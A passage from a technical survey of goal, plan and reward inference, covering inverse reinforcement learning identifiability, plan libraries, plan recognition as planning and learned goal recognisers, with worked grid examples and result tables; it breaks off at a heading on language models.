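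Cao and colleagues show that, under deterministic dynamics, a reward that depends only on the state is identifiable up to a constant if and only if chains of linked states connect all the states. Two states are linked if the agent could reach either in one step from the same state. No cell on the grid leads to both colours in one step, so no chain connects black cells to white ones. If the agent could also wait where it is, every cell would lead to both colours and the ambiguity would disappear.

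### Watching in more than one environment

The observer can collect a different kind of data instead of making more assumptions. Watching the agent once with the gate closed would settle the question about A, because only an agent that liked the attempt itself would keep pushing.

A second agent with the same rewards but less patience, say γ = 0.9, would also help. It enters A on its second action and stops on its third, so a bonus of 5 for entering and a penalty of 5 for stopping no longer cancel. Together they add 5 × (0.9 − 0.81) = 0.45 to the value of a trip to A, which multiplies the odds of going there by about 1.6. The observer can check which odds match the agent's behaviour.

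Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant. Each policy on its own leaves one unknown value per state. But the reward must be the same in both environments, so the two versions of the formula must agree:

(1/β) log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[v₁(s′)] = (1/β) log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[v₂(s′)].

With n states and k actions, this gives nk equations for 2n unknowns. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the condition in terms of shaping. The reward remains ambiguous if some potential in the first environment and some potential in the second change it in the same way, excluding potentials that only add a constant.

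Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test an observer can run. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix of the equations has rank 2n − 1, where rank is the number of independent equations. In a simulated grid of 100 cells, watching two experts was enough when one's moves went astray with probability 0.4 and the other's with probability 0.2. Changing only the discount factor also worked. In practice the observer has to estimate the dynamics, and small errors can change the rank, so two environments that barely differ are of little use.

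More environments do not always help. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can identify the reward if part of the state changes regardless of what the agent does or where it is, as the weather did in the earlier example. They therefore look for a reward that only has to predict behaviour in one particular new environment. This is possible exactly when watching an expert in that environment would not narrow down the reward any further.

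They tested this on a grid where the wind pushes the agent one extra cell at each step. After four experts, each with a different pattern of winds, further experts added nothing. The inferred reward still visibly differed from the true one, but it produced the right policy under new wind patterns. The same happened in a model of a firm deciding how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. Telling the observer that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment) made the weights fully identifiable.

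All of this assumes that the discount factors are known. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) cites Rust's result that choices do not determine the discount factor without further restrictions. For example, a person who never saves may be impatient or may enjoy spending. The observer also has to assume that the reward is the same in every environment, which is more plausible for one agent whose surroundings change than for two different people.

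### Choosing where to watch

If demonstrations are hard to collect and the environment is easy to change, the observer can choose the dynamics under which the agent acts, which is a form of active IRL. Earlier active IRL methods mostly kept the dynamics fixed and selected which states or trajectories to ask about.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first work through a list of available dynamics to get a rough estimate of the reward. They then repeatedly choose the dynamics that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. To measure how informative each set of dynamics would be, they calculate how much the best policy under it would change if those parts of the reward changed. If the policy would stay the same, watching the expert under those dynamics would reveal nothing about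 those parts.

They prove that, after the first phase, the expected loss from using the inferred reward falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. This holds for the worst case among the available dynamics, and the rate does not depend on how many there are. For other dynamics, there can also be an error from parts of the reward that none of the available dynamics reveal, and more demonstrations will not reduce it. The proof assumes that the expert is Boltzmann-rational with a known β and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

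Their main experiments used random problems with 20 states and five actions. Each method had 100 demonstrations from a list of ten dynamics, and they then tested it on 1,000 new ones. In one kind of list, a reward learned under any of the dynamics transferred poorly to all the others. In the other kind, it transferred well to some and badly to others. The figures are the largest loss on the new dynamics, multiplied by 100:

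| Method | Evenly different dynamics | Unevenly different dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| IRL, taking the dynamics in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one set of dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning, one set of dynamics | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When the dynamics differed from one another about equally, variety mattered most and choosing carefully added little. Careful choice helped much more when some of the dynamics were nearly redundant. The first phase is necessary for the proof, but it slightly worsened the results. With only one set of dynamics to learn from, IRL transferred worse than cloning, so inferring a reward gave no advantage when the data left too much of it undetermined. When all the available dynamics gave the same information about the reward, every method performed about equally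 well.

In a second test, an expert had to reach one of three goals in a maze, and the observer could choose among 100 mazes. When the observer actively chose mazes from the start, it needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as it did with 100 when taking the mazes in turn. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that it has no preference among the cells it can reach. An observer who saw only successful trips would have to guess this.

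## How is a plan recognised when the possible plans are known in advance?

An observer that already knows which plans an agent might follow does not need a reward function. It can use a plan library, a list of those plans and their steps prepared in advance, to find which plans account for the actions seen so far. It then predicts what the agent will do next from the remaining steps of those plans.

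Henry Kautz and James Allen gave the classic formulation of this problem in 1986. Kautz developed their idea into a full theory, with proofs and algorithms, in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (1991).

### Finding the fewest plans

Kautz's library is an event hierarchy, which links events in two ways. Some links connect a plan to its steps, so making a pasta dish has making a sauce as one of its steps. Others connect a general type of event to its special cases, so making pesto is one way of making a sauce. Kautz calls an event that is not a step in anything larger an End event. One of his examples has four of them:

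| End event | Steps |
|---|---|
| Hiking | Go to the woods |
| Hunting | Get a gun, go to the woods |
| Robbing a bank | Get a gun, go to a bank |
| Cashing a cheque | Go to a bank |

An observer who sees an agent get a gun cannot conclude that the agent is going hunting, or carrying out any plan at all, even though everyone who goes hunting gets a gun. A stronger rule, that anyone who gets a gun and goes to a bank is robbing it, would be wrong about a hunter who cashes a cheque on the way to the woods. It would also be useless until the observer had seen both steps, and the goal is usually to predict the second from the first.

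Kautz leaves the library as it is and adds some "closed-world" assumptions, which treat anything missing from the library as impossible:

- A general type of event has no special cases except the listed ones. If the only sauces are marinara, Alfredo and pesto, a cook who is making neither of the last two must be making marinara.
- An event cannot belong to two types unless the library has a type that combines them. A hunting trip is therefore never also the cashing of a cheque.
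- Every event is either an End event or a step in a listed plan.
- There are as few End events as the observations allow.

The observer can now reason from the actions to the plan:

1. The agent got a gun, so it is hunting or robbing a bank.
2. The agent went to a bank, so it is cashing a cheque or robbing the bank.
3. If there is only one End event, it must fit both descriptions. It is either a robbery or a hunting trip that is also the cashing of a cheque.
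4. The second assumption rules out the combination, so the agent is robbing the bank.

Step 3 lets the observer conclude that the agent is robbing the bank. Without it, the observer could conclude only that the agent is either robbing the bank or both hunting and cashing a cheque. If the observer then learns that there is no robbery, a single End event is no longer possible, so the observer has to allow two. These must be hunting and cashing a cheque, so the observer can predict a trip to the woods.

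When several explanations are equally simple, the observer concludes only what they have in common. Kautz applies the same reasoning to medical diagnosis, with diseases as the plans and symptoms as the steps. In his example, jaundice and pallor each have several possible causes, but haemolytic anaemia is the only single disease that explains both.

The method can also separate plans that an agent carries out at the same time. Suppose a computer user copies the file "foo" to "bar", copies "jack" to "sprat", and then deletes "foo". In Kautz's library, people copy a file either to rename it (copy it, then delete the original) or to modify it safely (make a backup, edit the original, then delete the backup). The file names show that the first and third commands together rename "foo", while the second belongs to some other plan. The program can then tell the user that a single "move" command would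 have renamed the file. It recognises the user's plan, although the plan is inefficient, because the library includes it.

The number of ways to group the actions into plans can grow exponentially with the number of actions. Kautz suggests assuming that each new action continues the most recently active plan that it fits, which keeps the number of groupings manageable.

### When the simplest explanation is improbable

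Counting plans ignores how common each plan is. Hunting and banking are both ordinary activities, and people who do both on the same day are much more common than bank robbers.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that on any given day the agent goes hunting with probability h, cashes a cheque with probability c and robs a bank with probability r, and that it decides on each independently. The observer knows that the agent got a gun and went to a bank that day. A robbery would account for both actions. Without one, the agent must have been both hunting and cashing a cheque, so

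P(robbery | gun and bank) = r / (r + (1 − r)hc).

| Hunting | Cashing a cheque | Robbery | Robbery, given the gun and the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 99% |
| 2% | 10% | 0.2% | 50% |
| 2% | 10% | 0.001% | 0.5% |

If all the plans are equally rare, the explanation with the fewest plans is also the most probable, because two rare plans rarely happen on the same day. With the more realistic figures in the last row, Kautz's rule still gives robbery as the answer, which is wrong 199 times in 200. Kautz accepts that his theory is too weak when an observer needs to know the most likely plan, and suggests adding probabilities to it.

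Charniak and Goldman (1991), in *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition*, recognised plans with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of uncertain facts and the influences between them. They published a fuller version in 1993. As *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) describes the method, each high-level plan is a node with a prior probability, and the nodes below it represent its parts. The observer fixes the values of the nodes it has evidence about and calculates the probabilities of the rest. Their program Wimp3, which *Dynamic Construction of Belief Networks* (1990) describes, read stories one word at a time and used such networks to work out what the characters were trying to do.

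The priors are hard to obtain. Charniak and Goldman wrote in *Plan Recognition in Stories and in Life* (1989) that they would have liked to collect statistics for the priors but had "no idea how to go about doing this".

### Modelling how an agent carries out its plans

These networks still leave out one kind of evidence. If an agent has had several chances to take the next step of a plan and has not taken it, the observer should begin to doubt that it is following that plan. Goldman, Geib and Miller (1999), in *A New Model of Plan Recognition*, point out that earlier systems could not represent the fact that an action had not happened yet. They start instead from a model of how an agent acts:

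1. The agent chooses one or more plans, and a method for each if the library offers several.
2. Every step that it could take now goes into a set of pending actions.
3. The agent picks an action from this set and carries it out.
4. That action leaves the set, any steps that it makes possible join the set, and the agent returns to step 3.

The observer needs probabilities for which plans the agent chooses, which methods it chooses and which pending action it takes next. It then uses Bayes' rule to infer the plans from the actions.

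In the gun-and-bank case, this makes the order of events informative. Suppose that robbers and hunters always get the gun first, that nobody goes hiking, and that the agent is equally likely to pick any pending action. A robber with no other plans is certain to get a gun and then go to a bank. Someone who is hunting and cashing a cheque gets the gun first half the time, and after that goes to the bank before the woods half the time, so this sequence has a probability of 1/4. With the priors in the last row of the table, seeing the agent get a gun and then go to a bank as its first two actions raises the probability of robbery from 0.5% to about 1.8%.

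Goldman and colleagues give the example of an operator on a space station. An operator who wants more power may open a panel and start a generator. An operator who wants more oxygen may do the same and then start an oxygen generator. Once the operator has opened the panel and started the first generator, each goal has a probability of 64%. The total is more than 100% because the operator may have both goals. If the operator then checks the temperature instead of starting the oxygen generator, the probability of the power goal rises to 74% and that of the oxygen goal falls to 48%. The prior can also depend on the situation. For example, the operator is more likely to want extra power if the crew is preparing for a spacewalk.

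The model also covers cases where the observer helps the agent. For example, one plan might have the steps a, b, c and another the steps a, d, e, and the agent adopts each with probability 1/2, independently of the other. After the agent does a, each plan has a probability of 2/3. If the agent then does b, the probability of the first plan rises to 1 and that of the second falls to 1/3. But if the observer does b for the agent, both stay at 2/3, because the observer's own action is no evidence of what the agent wants. Ortega and colleagues make the same correction for a clone that would otherwise learn from its own choices.

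Goldman and colleagues tested all their examples with a working program but did not claim it was efficient. Geib and Goldman published a later version in 2009, in which the observer can infer plans by simulating the execution model.

### Plans as grammars

A grammar of English breaks a sentence into phrases and the phrases into words. Pynadath and Wellman (2000), in *Probabilistic State-Dependent Grammars for Plan Recognition*, break a plan into subplans and actions in the same way. Two of their rules for motorway driving are

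Drive → Pass Drive
Pass → Left Right

The first rule means that the driver overtakes another car and then carries on driving. The second means that the driver overtakes by moving left and then back to the right. Each rule has a probability, which depends on the state of the road and the driver. For instance, overtaking is very unlikely if the driver prefers to go slower than the car in front or is close to the intended exit. The full model also includes waiting for a gap and abandoning a lane change.

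The observer can see the cars' positions and speeds but not the driver's preferred speed, intended exit or aggressiveness, so it estimates these along with the current manoeuvre. Pynadath and Wellman therefore infer some of what the driver wants, but only by choosing from a limited set of values they specified in advance.

Pynadath and Wellman's traffic model has 14 plans, 7 actions and 15 state features. Updating beliefs about such a model with a general-purpose network would require tracking more than 10²⁵ probabilities. Pynadath and Wellman used the structure of the grammar to cut each update to one second on a workstation of the period.

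The drawback is that the steps of each plan must come in a fixed order. If they can come in any order, the grammar needs a separate rule for every possible sequence, or over 3.6 million rules for a plan with ten steps. Goldman and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping steps that could come in any order together in the pending set.

### Agents that know someone is watching

All these methods assume something about how the agent regards the observer. In 1981 Cohen, Perrault and Allen distinguished between keyhole recognition, in which the agent acts without regard to the observer, and intended recognition, in which it acts so that the observer will understand. Kautz's work and that of Goldman and colleagues both deal with the keyhole case. A teacher who exaggerates a movement for a pupil is an example of the intended case, in which the observer can draw stronger conclusions.

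Charniak and Goldman describe a similar difference between life and stories. If a story mentions a rope in a closet and then a suicide, readers suspect a hanging. In real life, the rope would be weak evidence, because many homes contain one. Let e be the prior probability that the rope is the object used in the plan, and let ρ be the probability that an arbitrary object is a rope. When all the probabilities are small, finding out about the rope multiplies the probability that the plan involved one by about

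1 + e/ρ.

If e is a hundredth of ρ, the evidence adds only 1%. But authors mainly mention things that matter. If they are k times as likely to mention an object when it plays a part in the plan, the mention itself multiplies e by k. With k = 1,000, the multiplier rises from 1.01 to 11. These figures are invented, but Charniak and Goldman expect k to be very large.

An agent may also want to hide its plan. Suppose a robber who knows Kautz's library gets a gun, walks in the woods and then goes to the bank. No single plan includes both the woods and the bank, so the observer needs at least two plans to explain these actions. They could be robbery and hiking, robbery and hunting, or hunting and cashing a cheque. Because the last pair doesn't include robbery, the walk prevents the observer from concluding that there is one.

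Probabilities help only if they take possible deception into account. Pynadath and Wellman also modelled air combat, where each pilot's behaviour depends on what the other does. They say that their grammar is too weak for an observer to reason about how the agent is responding to the observer, which this situation requires.

### What the library has to contain

Plan recognition from a library works only if the agent's plan is in the library and the agent carries it out correctly. The agent does not have to be rational, and the method does not estimate a reward. The agent may follow a wasteful plan, as the computer user did, or one that defeats its own purpose.

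Suppose the library contains the seven shortest routes on the grid, one to A and six to B. The observer takes its priors from the record, 90% for A and 10% for B, and treats the routes to B as equally likely. If the agent's first step is east, half the routes to B are still possible, and the probability of A rises to 95%. A second step east raises it to 98%, since only one route to B passes through A. If the agent then goes north instead of stopping, B is certain.

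The observer can also interpret a step from (1,0) to (1,1), where the clone had no data to follow. Only routes to B go that way, so the observer can predict that the agent will continue north or east. But if the agent steps back to (1,0), no route in the library fits, so the observer has no explanation.

Kautz suggests covering mistakes with an extra End event called Error, with a version for every action. This would account for a single wrong step, but he notes that people also make planning errors and change their minds halfway through. His method also cannot recognise a new plan. He argues that plan recognition is essentially about stereotypical behaviour and that understanding a new plan is more like learning.

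Libraries are therefore most useful where people or machines follow set procedures. Goldman and colleagues designed their model for systems that help industrial operators through emergency procedures. If the observed agent is a program, its plans can serve as the library. *The Automated Mapping of Plans for Plan Recognition* (1994) describes how to turn such plans directly into a probabilistic model for an observer. In either setting, the observer can begin without the record of the agent's past behaviour that cloning and IRL need.

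A library is much less practical when an agent can reach its goal in many ways. Even on the grid, the number of routes is unlimited if the agent can take detours. An observer that knows what each action does can instead work out the possible plans as it needs them.

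## How is a goal recognised without a list of plans?

*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaces the plan library with a planner, a program that searches for an efficient sequence of actions leading to a given goal. The observer still needs a list of candidate goals, but nobody has to write down the ways of reaching them.

The observer gives the planner the starting situation and a model of each action: the facts that must hold before the agent can take it, the facts it makes true, the facts it makes false, and its cost. On the grid, a step east from (0,0) requires the agent to be there, moves it to (1,0) and costs 1. This is the same information as the dynamics and step rewards of an MDP, except that each action has only one possible outcome in a given state.

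### Keeping the goals that fit

Ramírez and Geffner's first method keeps a goal if at least one optimal plan for it contains the observed actions in the order they were observed. Other actions may come in between, so the observer doesn't have to see every step. For example, the plan a, b, c, d, e, a fits the observations b, d, a but not b, d, c.

Turning the observations into extra goals avoids the need to list every optimal plan. The model gains a new fact for each observed action, which becomes true only if the agent takes that action after the earlier observed ones. The planner then finds the lowest cost of reaching a candidate goal, with and without the requirement that all the new facts also be true. If the two costs are equal, the goal remains a candidate.

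In one example, an agent is stacking lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". The shortest plan for each word has 14 actions. The observer sees the agent take T off A, take R off E and later pick up T. Only "tray" can still be spelled in 14 actions when the plan has to include all three observed actions, so the observer rules out the other two words.

With about 20 candidate words, an average of 10.3 remained after seeing a tenth of the agent's actions, 2.1 after seeing half, and 1.2 after seeing the whole plan. The exact calculation took at least 20 minutes per problem. A rough estimate without search took less than half a second, and the sets of goals it kept overlapped with the exact ones by 74% to 94%.

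On the grid, the filter is less useful. If the agent goes east twice, both A and B remain possible, because one of the shortest routes to B passes through A. If it goes from (1,0) to (1,1) and back, no optimal plan for either goal fits, so neither the filter nor the library of seven routes can explain the path.

### Ranking goals by cost

Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the filter with probabilities. For each goal G and observed actions O, the planner finds two costs:

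- c(G, O), the cost of the cheapest plan for G that complies with the observations
- c(G, not O), the cost of the cheapest plan for G that does not comply with them

The difference between them is

Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, not O),

and the likelihood of the observations is

P(O | G) = exp(−β c(G, O)) / [exp(−β c(G, O)) + exp(−β c(G, not O))] = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)).

Bayes' rule then combines this likelihood with a prior for each goal. A goal gains support if reaching it without the observed actions would have required a detour, and loses support if the observed actions were themselves a detour.

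Suppose the agent has taken one step east from the start, and let β be 1. A plan for A costs 2 with that step and 4 without it, because the agent would otherwise have to go round through the middle row. The likelihood for A is therefore 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88. A plan for B costs 4 either way, so its likelihood is 0.50. With equal priors, the probability of A is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.50), or 0.64. With priors of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, taken from the record of ten trips, the probability of A is 0.94.

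The first row of the table shows this calculation, and the others show what happens after more steps:

| Observed steps | Costs for A, with and without them | Costs for B, with and without them | P(O given A) | P(O given B) | P(A), equal priors | P(A), priors 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 2, 4 | 4, 4 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| East, east | 2, 4 | 4, 4 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
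| East, east, north | 4, 2 | 4, 4 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| East, north, south | 4, 2 | 6, 4 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

In the last row, the agent has stepped off the bottom row and back. The likelihood is now equally low for both goals, so the observer returns to its priors instead of being left with no explanation.

### What the formula leaves out

The second step east should have lowered the probability of B, but it left the probabilities unchanged. An agent that picked at random among the six shortest routes to B would start with two steps east only one time in six, yet the formula still gives a likelihood of 0.50.

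The cause is an approximation. The full likelihood would add up the probabilities of all the plans that fit:

P(O | G) = Σ P(π | G), with the sum over every plan π for G that complies with O.

Ramírez and Geffner's formula follows from taking P(π | G) to be proportional to exp(−β c(π)) and keeping only the largest term among the plans that comply with the observations, and only the largest among those that do not. They give the example of four plans with the same low cost, only one of which fits the observations. Not seeing those actions should be three times as likely as seeing them, but the formula makes the two equally likely. The approximation is reasonable when one plan on each side has a much lower cost than the rest, but on an open grid many routes have the same length. If the likelihood for B were one sixth and A's stayed at 0.88, the probability of A would rise from 0.64 to 0.84.

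The Boltzmann rule for single steps gives the same likelihoods after the first move. For an agent heading to A, going east from the start has a Q of −2 and going north has a Q of −4, so the agent goes east with probability 0.88. For an agent heading to B, both moves have a Q of −4, so it goes east with probability 0.50. The two methods agree here because the start has only two available moves, so an agent that doesn't go east must go north.

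The single-step rule and the cost difference can disagree elsewhere, because the single-step rule has one term for every available action, while the cost difference always compares two plans. The single-step rule also multiplies in a new probability at each step. From (1,0), where three moves are available, it gives a second step east a probability of 0.79 if the goal is A and 0.47 if it is B. The likelihood of both steps together is then 0.69 for A and 0.23 for B, and with equal priors the probability of A rises to 0.75.

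### How well the planner worked

Ramírez and Geffner tested the cost-difference method in six domains: stacking blocks into words, moving keys around a grid of locked cells, delivering packages, attacking a computer network, moving around a campus and preparing meals in a kitchen. The number of candidate goals ranged from 2 to 20. In each domain they showed the observer 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or all of the actions in a hidden plan, and averaged the results over 15 problems at each percentage.

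They compared planners that differed in how hard they looked for the cheapest plan. An optimal planner guarantees to find it, while a greedy planner stops at the first plan that works. The block-stacking task, Block Words, had 20 possible words and needed 40 planning problems for every recognition problem, two for each word. A method was correct if the true word was among those it ranked highest, including ties:

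| Actions seen | Optimal planner: correct | Words tied for first | Time | Greedy planner: correct | Words tied for first | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 6.0 | 1,184 s | 0% | 1.7 | 53 s |
| 30% | 100% | 3.3 | 1,269 s | 50% | 2.0 | 53 s |
| 50% | 100% | 2.2 | 1,423 s | 54% | 1.2 | 53 s |
| 70% | 100% | 1.3 | 1,788 s | 73% | 1.2 | 53 s |
| 100% | 100% | 1.1 | 2,100 s | 73% | 1.1 | 53 s |

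With the optimal planner, the method always ranked the true word first, though with few observations about six candidates tied. The greedy planner was 22 to 39 times faster but much less accurate. The method ranks candidates by the difference in cost between two plans, so a few unnecessary actions in either plan can change the ranking. A third planner, which kept improving its plans for about four minutes, was correct 75% of the time when a tenth of the actions were visible, and matched the optimal planner's accuracy at all other levels of visibility.

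Block Words was the hardest domain for the greedy planner. In the network-attack task, by contrast, it always ranked the true goal first or tied for first, and took about four to six seconds. But all these tests favoured the method, because the hidden plans came from the same model of actions that the observer used, and in four of the six domains they were optimal.

### What a model of actions can represent

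A planner can also handle agents with several goals at once. In the network-attack task, the candidate goals included combinations of up to three attacks on different servers. The planner can find a single plan for a combination, including any steps that serve more than one attack. With a plan library, someone has to work out how the separate plans fit together.

The planning approach can also use a library if the observer has one. The campus, kitchen and network-attack models all came from earlier plan libraries. *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2016, written in 2009) shows how to translate libraries into models of actions, including libraries whose plans refer back to themselves.

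The approach mainly requires accurate knowledge of what the actions do and what they cost the agent. The 2010 method also assumes that actions always have the same effects and that both agent and observer know the starting situation. A year later, *Goal Recognition over POMDPs*, by Ramírez and Geffner, extended the approach to actions with random results and agents that can see only part of their surroundings. In that version, the observer knows everything in the agent's model of the world except its goal.

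The observer still needs a short list of goals the agent might have, but it infers much less about the agent than in IRL because the action costs are given and it only has to choose among those goals.

### How people recognise goals

Baker and colleagues developed their model of inverse planning independently, to explain how people recognise goals. It applies the Boltzmann rule at every step, so it needs the value of every action in every state for each candidate goal. Unlike the cost-difference method, it also requires observations of every action up to the present.

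They considered several ideas of what a goal might be. Suppose a woman walking down a street suddenly turns and runs the other way. Perhaps she is heading for one place in an erratic way, has changed her mind, or has finished an errand and is now on her way somewhere else. Each explanation corresponds to a model:

- M1 assumes one fixed goal, so it can explain a detour only as a mistake.
- M2 allows the goal to change, with a fixed probability after each action.
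- M3 allows the agent to visit another place on the way to its final goal.

A simple alternative, H, looks only at the latest movement and assumes that the agent is heading for whatever it has just moved towards.

In their first experiment, 16 people watched animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals. They were told that the dots were intelligent aliens, each heading for a goal. The animations paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. The 99 animations varied the position of one goal, the path, and whether a wall in the maze had a gap.

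M2 explained the ratings best, with β = 2 and a 25% chance of changing goal after each action. M1 and H are special cases of M2 in which the chance of changing goal is zero or one, so M2 was bound to fit at least as well as either. The 25% is more informative than the fit because it suggests that viewers used the earlier path but gave more weight to recent movements.

When the wall was solid, a dot going round it could be heading for either of two goals behind it, and viewers rated the two about equally likely until the dot had passed the wall. When the wall had a gap that offered a short cut to one goal, viewers soon began to doubt that a dot going round the wall was heading for that goal, because it would have used the gap. A rule based only on the dot's direction could not explain this difference.

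Inverse planning can also predict what an agent will do next. The observer works out the action probabilities for each goal, then averages them according to how probable the goals are:

P(next action | past actions) = Σ P(next action | G) P(G | past actions), with the sum over every goal G.

Suppose the agent on the grid has gone east and then north to (1,1), where the clone had no data. With β = 1, a fixed goal and equal priors, the probability that the goal is B is now 71%. The observer can therefore predict that the agent will next go east with probability 44%, north 33%, south 17% and west 6%. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) used an early version of the model to make such predictions for new situations and changed surroundings.

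These experiments test how people interpret behaviour, not whether their interpretations are right. The viewers also knew that the dots had goals, and they could see the possible goals.

### Cheaper calculations for routes

Running a planner twice for every goal is slow if the observer has to update its conclusions after each step. Masters and Sardina (2018), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for the Path-Planning Domain*, found two short cuts for agents moving around a known map. The first subtracts the cost of the best route overall, instead of the best route that avoids the observations:

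Δ₁ = c(G, O) − c(G).

The observer can calculate c(G) before the agent sets off. Δ₁ provably equals the original difference unless every optimal route to the goal includes the observations.

The first step east on the grid is one of these exceptions, because the only shortest route to A begins with it. Δ₁ is zero for both A and B, so the observer loses the evidence that made A more probable. Masters and Sardina argue that such cases are rare. They also prove that an exception leaves the ranking of the goals unchanged if the observed route is suboptimal for every other goal. The grid doesn't meet this condition, because the observed route is optimal for B too.

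The second short cut uses only the starting point s and the agent's present location n:

Δ₂ = c(n, G) − c(s, G).

Δ₂ always ranks the goals in the same order as Δ₁, because the cost of the path so far is the same for every goal and cancels out. For an agent at (1,1), Δ₂ is 0 for A and −2 for B, so B ranks above A whether the agent took two steps or twenty to get there.

They tested the formulas on 990 problems adapted from standard maps. The exception never arose in the randomly generated problems, and Δ₁ always gave the same probabilities as the original formula. In a representative set of 156 problems, the original took between 5 and 19 times as long on average. The probabilities from Δ₂ often differed, but the most probable goal was always the same, allowing for ties.

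*Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) applies this to airport security. Passengers may cross a terminal several times to buy a newspaper or a coffee before going to their gate. Staff protecting a particular gate can calculate in advance how close a passenger from a given entrance must come before that gate is the most probable destination, and watch only that area instead of following everyone.

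### Learning how to reach each goal

Even a fast planner needs a correct model of the actions, which an expert usually has to write. *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi, 2022) lets the observer learn by practice instead. For each candidate goal, the program GRAQL sets a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and zero for everything else, then uses reinforcement learning to estimate Q(s, a) with a discount factor of 0.9. To recognise an agent's goal, it selects the one whose Q-values best fit the observed actions.

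One way to measure the fit is to add up the values of the observed actions. On the grid, suppose the reward comes with the step that reaches the goal and the values are exact. An initial step east is worth 90 for A, which is then one step away, and 72.9 for B, so A fits better. But an initial step north is worth 72.9 for both, even though it is a detour on the way to A and a good start towards B. Nearby goals get higher sums, which partly hides how well the agent is choosing for each goal. Another measure avoids this by turning the values for each goal into action probabilities and comparing those with the agent's choices.

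Amado and colleagues compared these measures with the 2010 planning method on block stacking, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and a grid. Each problem had four similar goals. The table gives F-scores, which combine how often a method includes the true goal with how few wrong goals it includes. In the noisy tests, each agent took two wrong steps and then had to recover:

| Domain | Observations | Planner | Learned action probabilities | Sum of learned values |
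|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | Without noise | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Hanoi | Without noise | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Grid | Without noise | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Blocks | With noise | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Hanoi | With noise | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Grid | With noise | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The planner usually included the true goal in its answer but often left others tied with it, which lowered its score. The learned methods did better in most cases, but the planner did best on the noisy grid. Each domain and setting had only ten problems, so small differences mean little.

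GRAQL stores a value for every pair of state and action, which is impractical when either can vary continuously. DRACO, presented in *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2025), instead trains a neural network for each goal and measures how far each observed action is from the action each network would produce. It can work from camera images or the movements of a robot arm.

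In tests with a simulated arm reaching for one of several targets, DRACO generally recognised the target better than GRAQL, which had to divide the space into small cells. DRACO trained in about 14 minutes, compared with 18 hours for GRAQL, although only DRACO used a graphics processor. Once trained, each needed about a tenth of a second to recognise a goal, while the planning method needed about two seconds. But the planning method had the highest F-score in a small maze with lava when only 10% or 30% of the actions were visible.

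DRACO needs a simulator to train in and must learn a new policy for every new goal. DRACO and GRAQL both train on their own attempts, so they learn how an agent could reach each goal, which may differ from how the observed agent does it. GRAIL avoids this problem by learning its policies from demonstrations.

Amado and colleagues consider it unnecessary to infer the agent's reward with IRL first, as some earlier work did. If the goals are already listed, the observer can write a reward for each one. It needs IRL only if it does not know what reaching a goal involves, or what the agent tries to minimise on the way.

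### Measuring intention without costs

Goal recognition can also help with planning. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (Rosa, Honorio and colleagues, 2026) treats a planner's unfinished plans as observed behaviour and assesses how strongly each one seems aimed at the goal. The planner then explores the most promising ones first.

They avoid measuring this by cost, since finding a cheap plan is the problem the planner is trying to solve. Instead, they start with a distribution d_G over the ways an agent aiming at G might behave. Adding the observations gives an updated distribution d_{O,G}, and the likelihood is

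P(O | G) = exp(−D(d_{O,G} ‖ d_G)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the update has moved the distribution. If the observations are typical of an agent aiming at G, the distribution hardly changes and the likelihood is close to 1.

Suppose d_G gives equal probability to the six shortest routes to B on the grid. One step east leaves three of them, so the divergence is ln 2 and the likelihood of B is 1/2. A second step east leaves one, so the divergence is ln 6 and the likelihood is 1/6. The cost-difference formula missed this drop. If the direct route is the only one considered for A, the likelihood of A stays at 1. With priors of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, the probability of A is then 95% after one step and 98% after two, the same as with the library of seven routes.

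A real planner cannot list all the routes, so Rosa and colleagues sample 100 plans from a simplified problem in which no action makes a fact false. They estimate each fact's probability from how often it appears in these plans, then multiply the probabilities of the facts in an unfinished plan as if the facts were independent.

Using the resulting score to break ties in an existing planner raised the number of problems it solved from 1,510 to an average of 1,560 out of 1,831, but its plans tended to have higher costs. The experiments show that the score is useful for search, but they did not test whether it can be used to recognise another agent's goal.

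### Language models as goal recognisers

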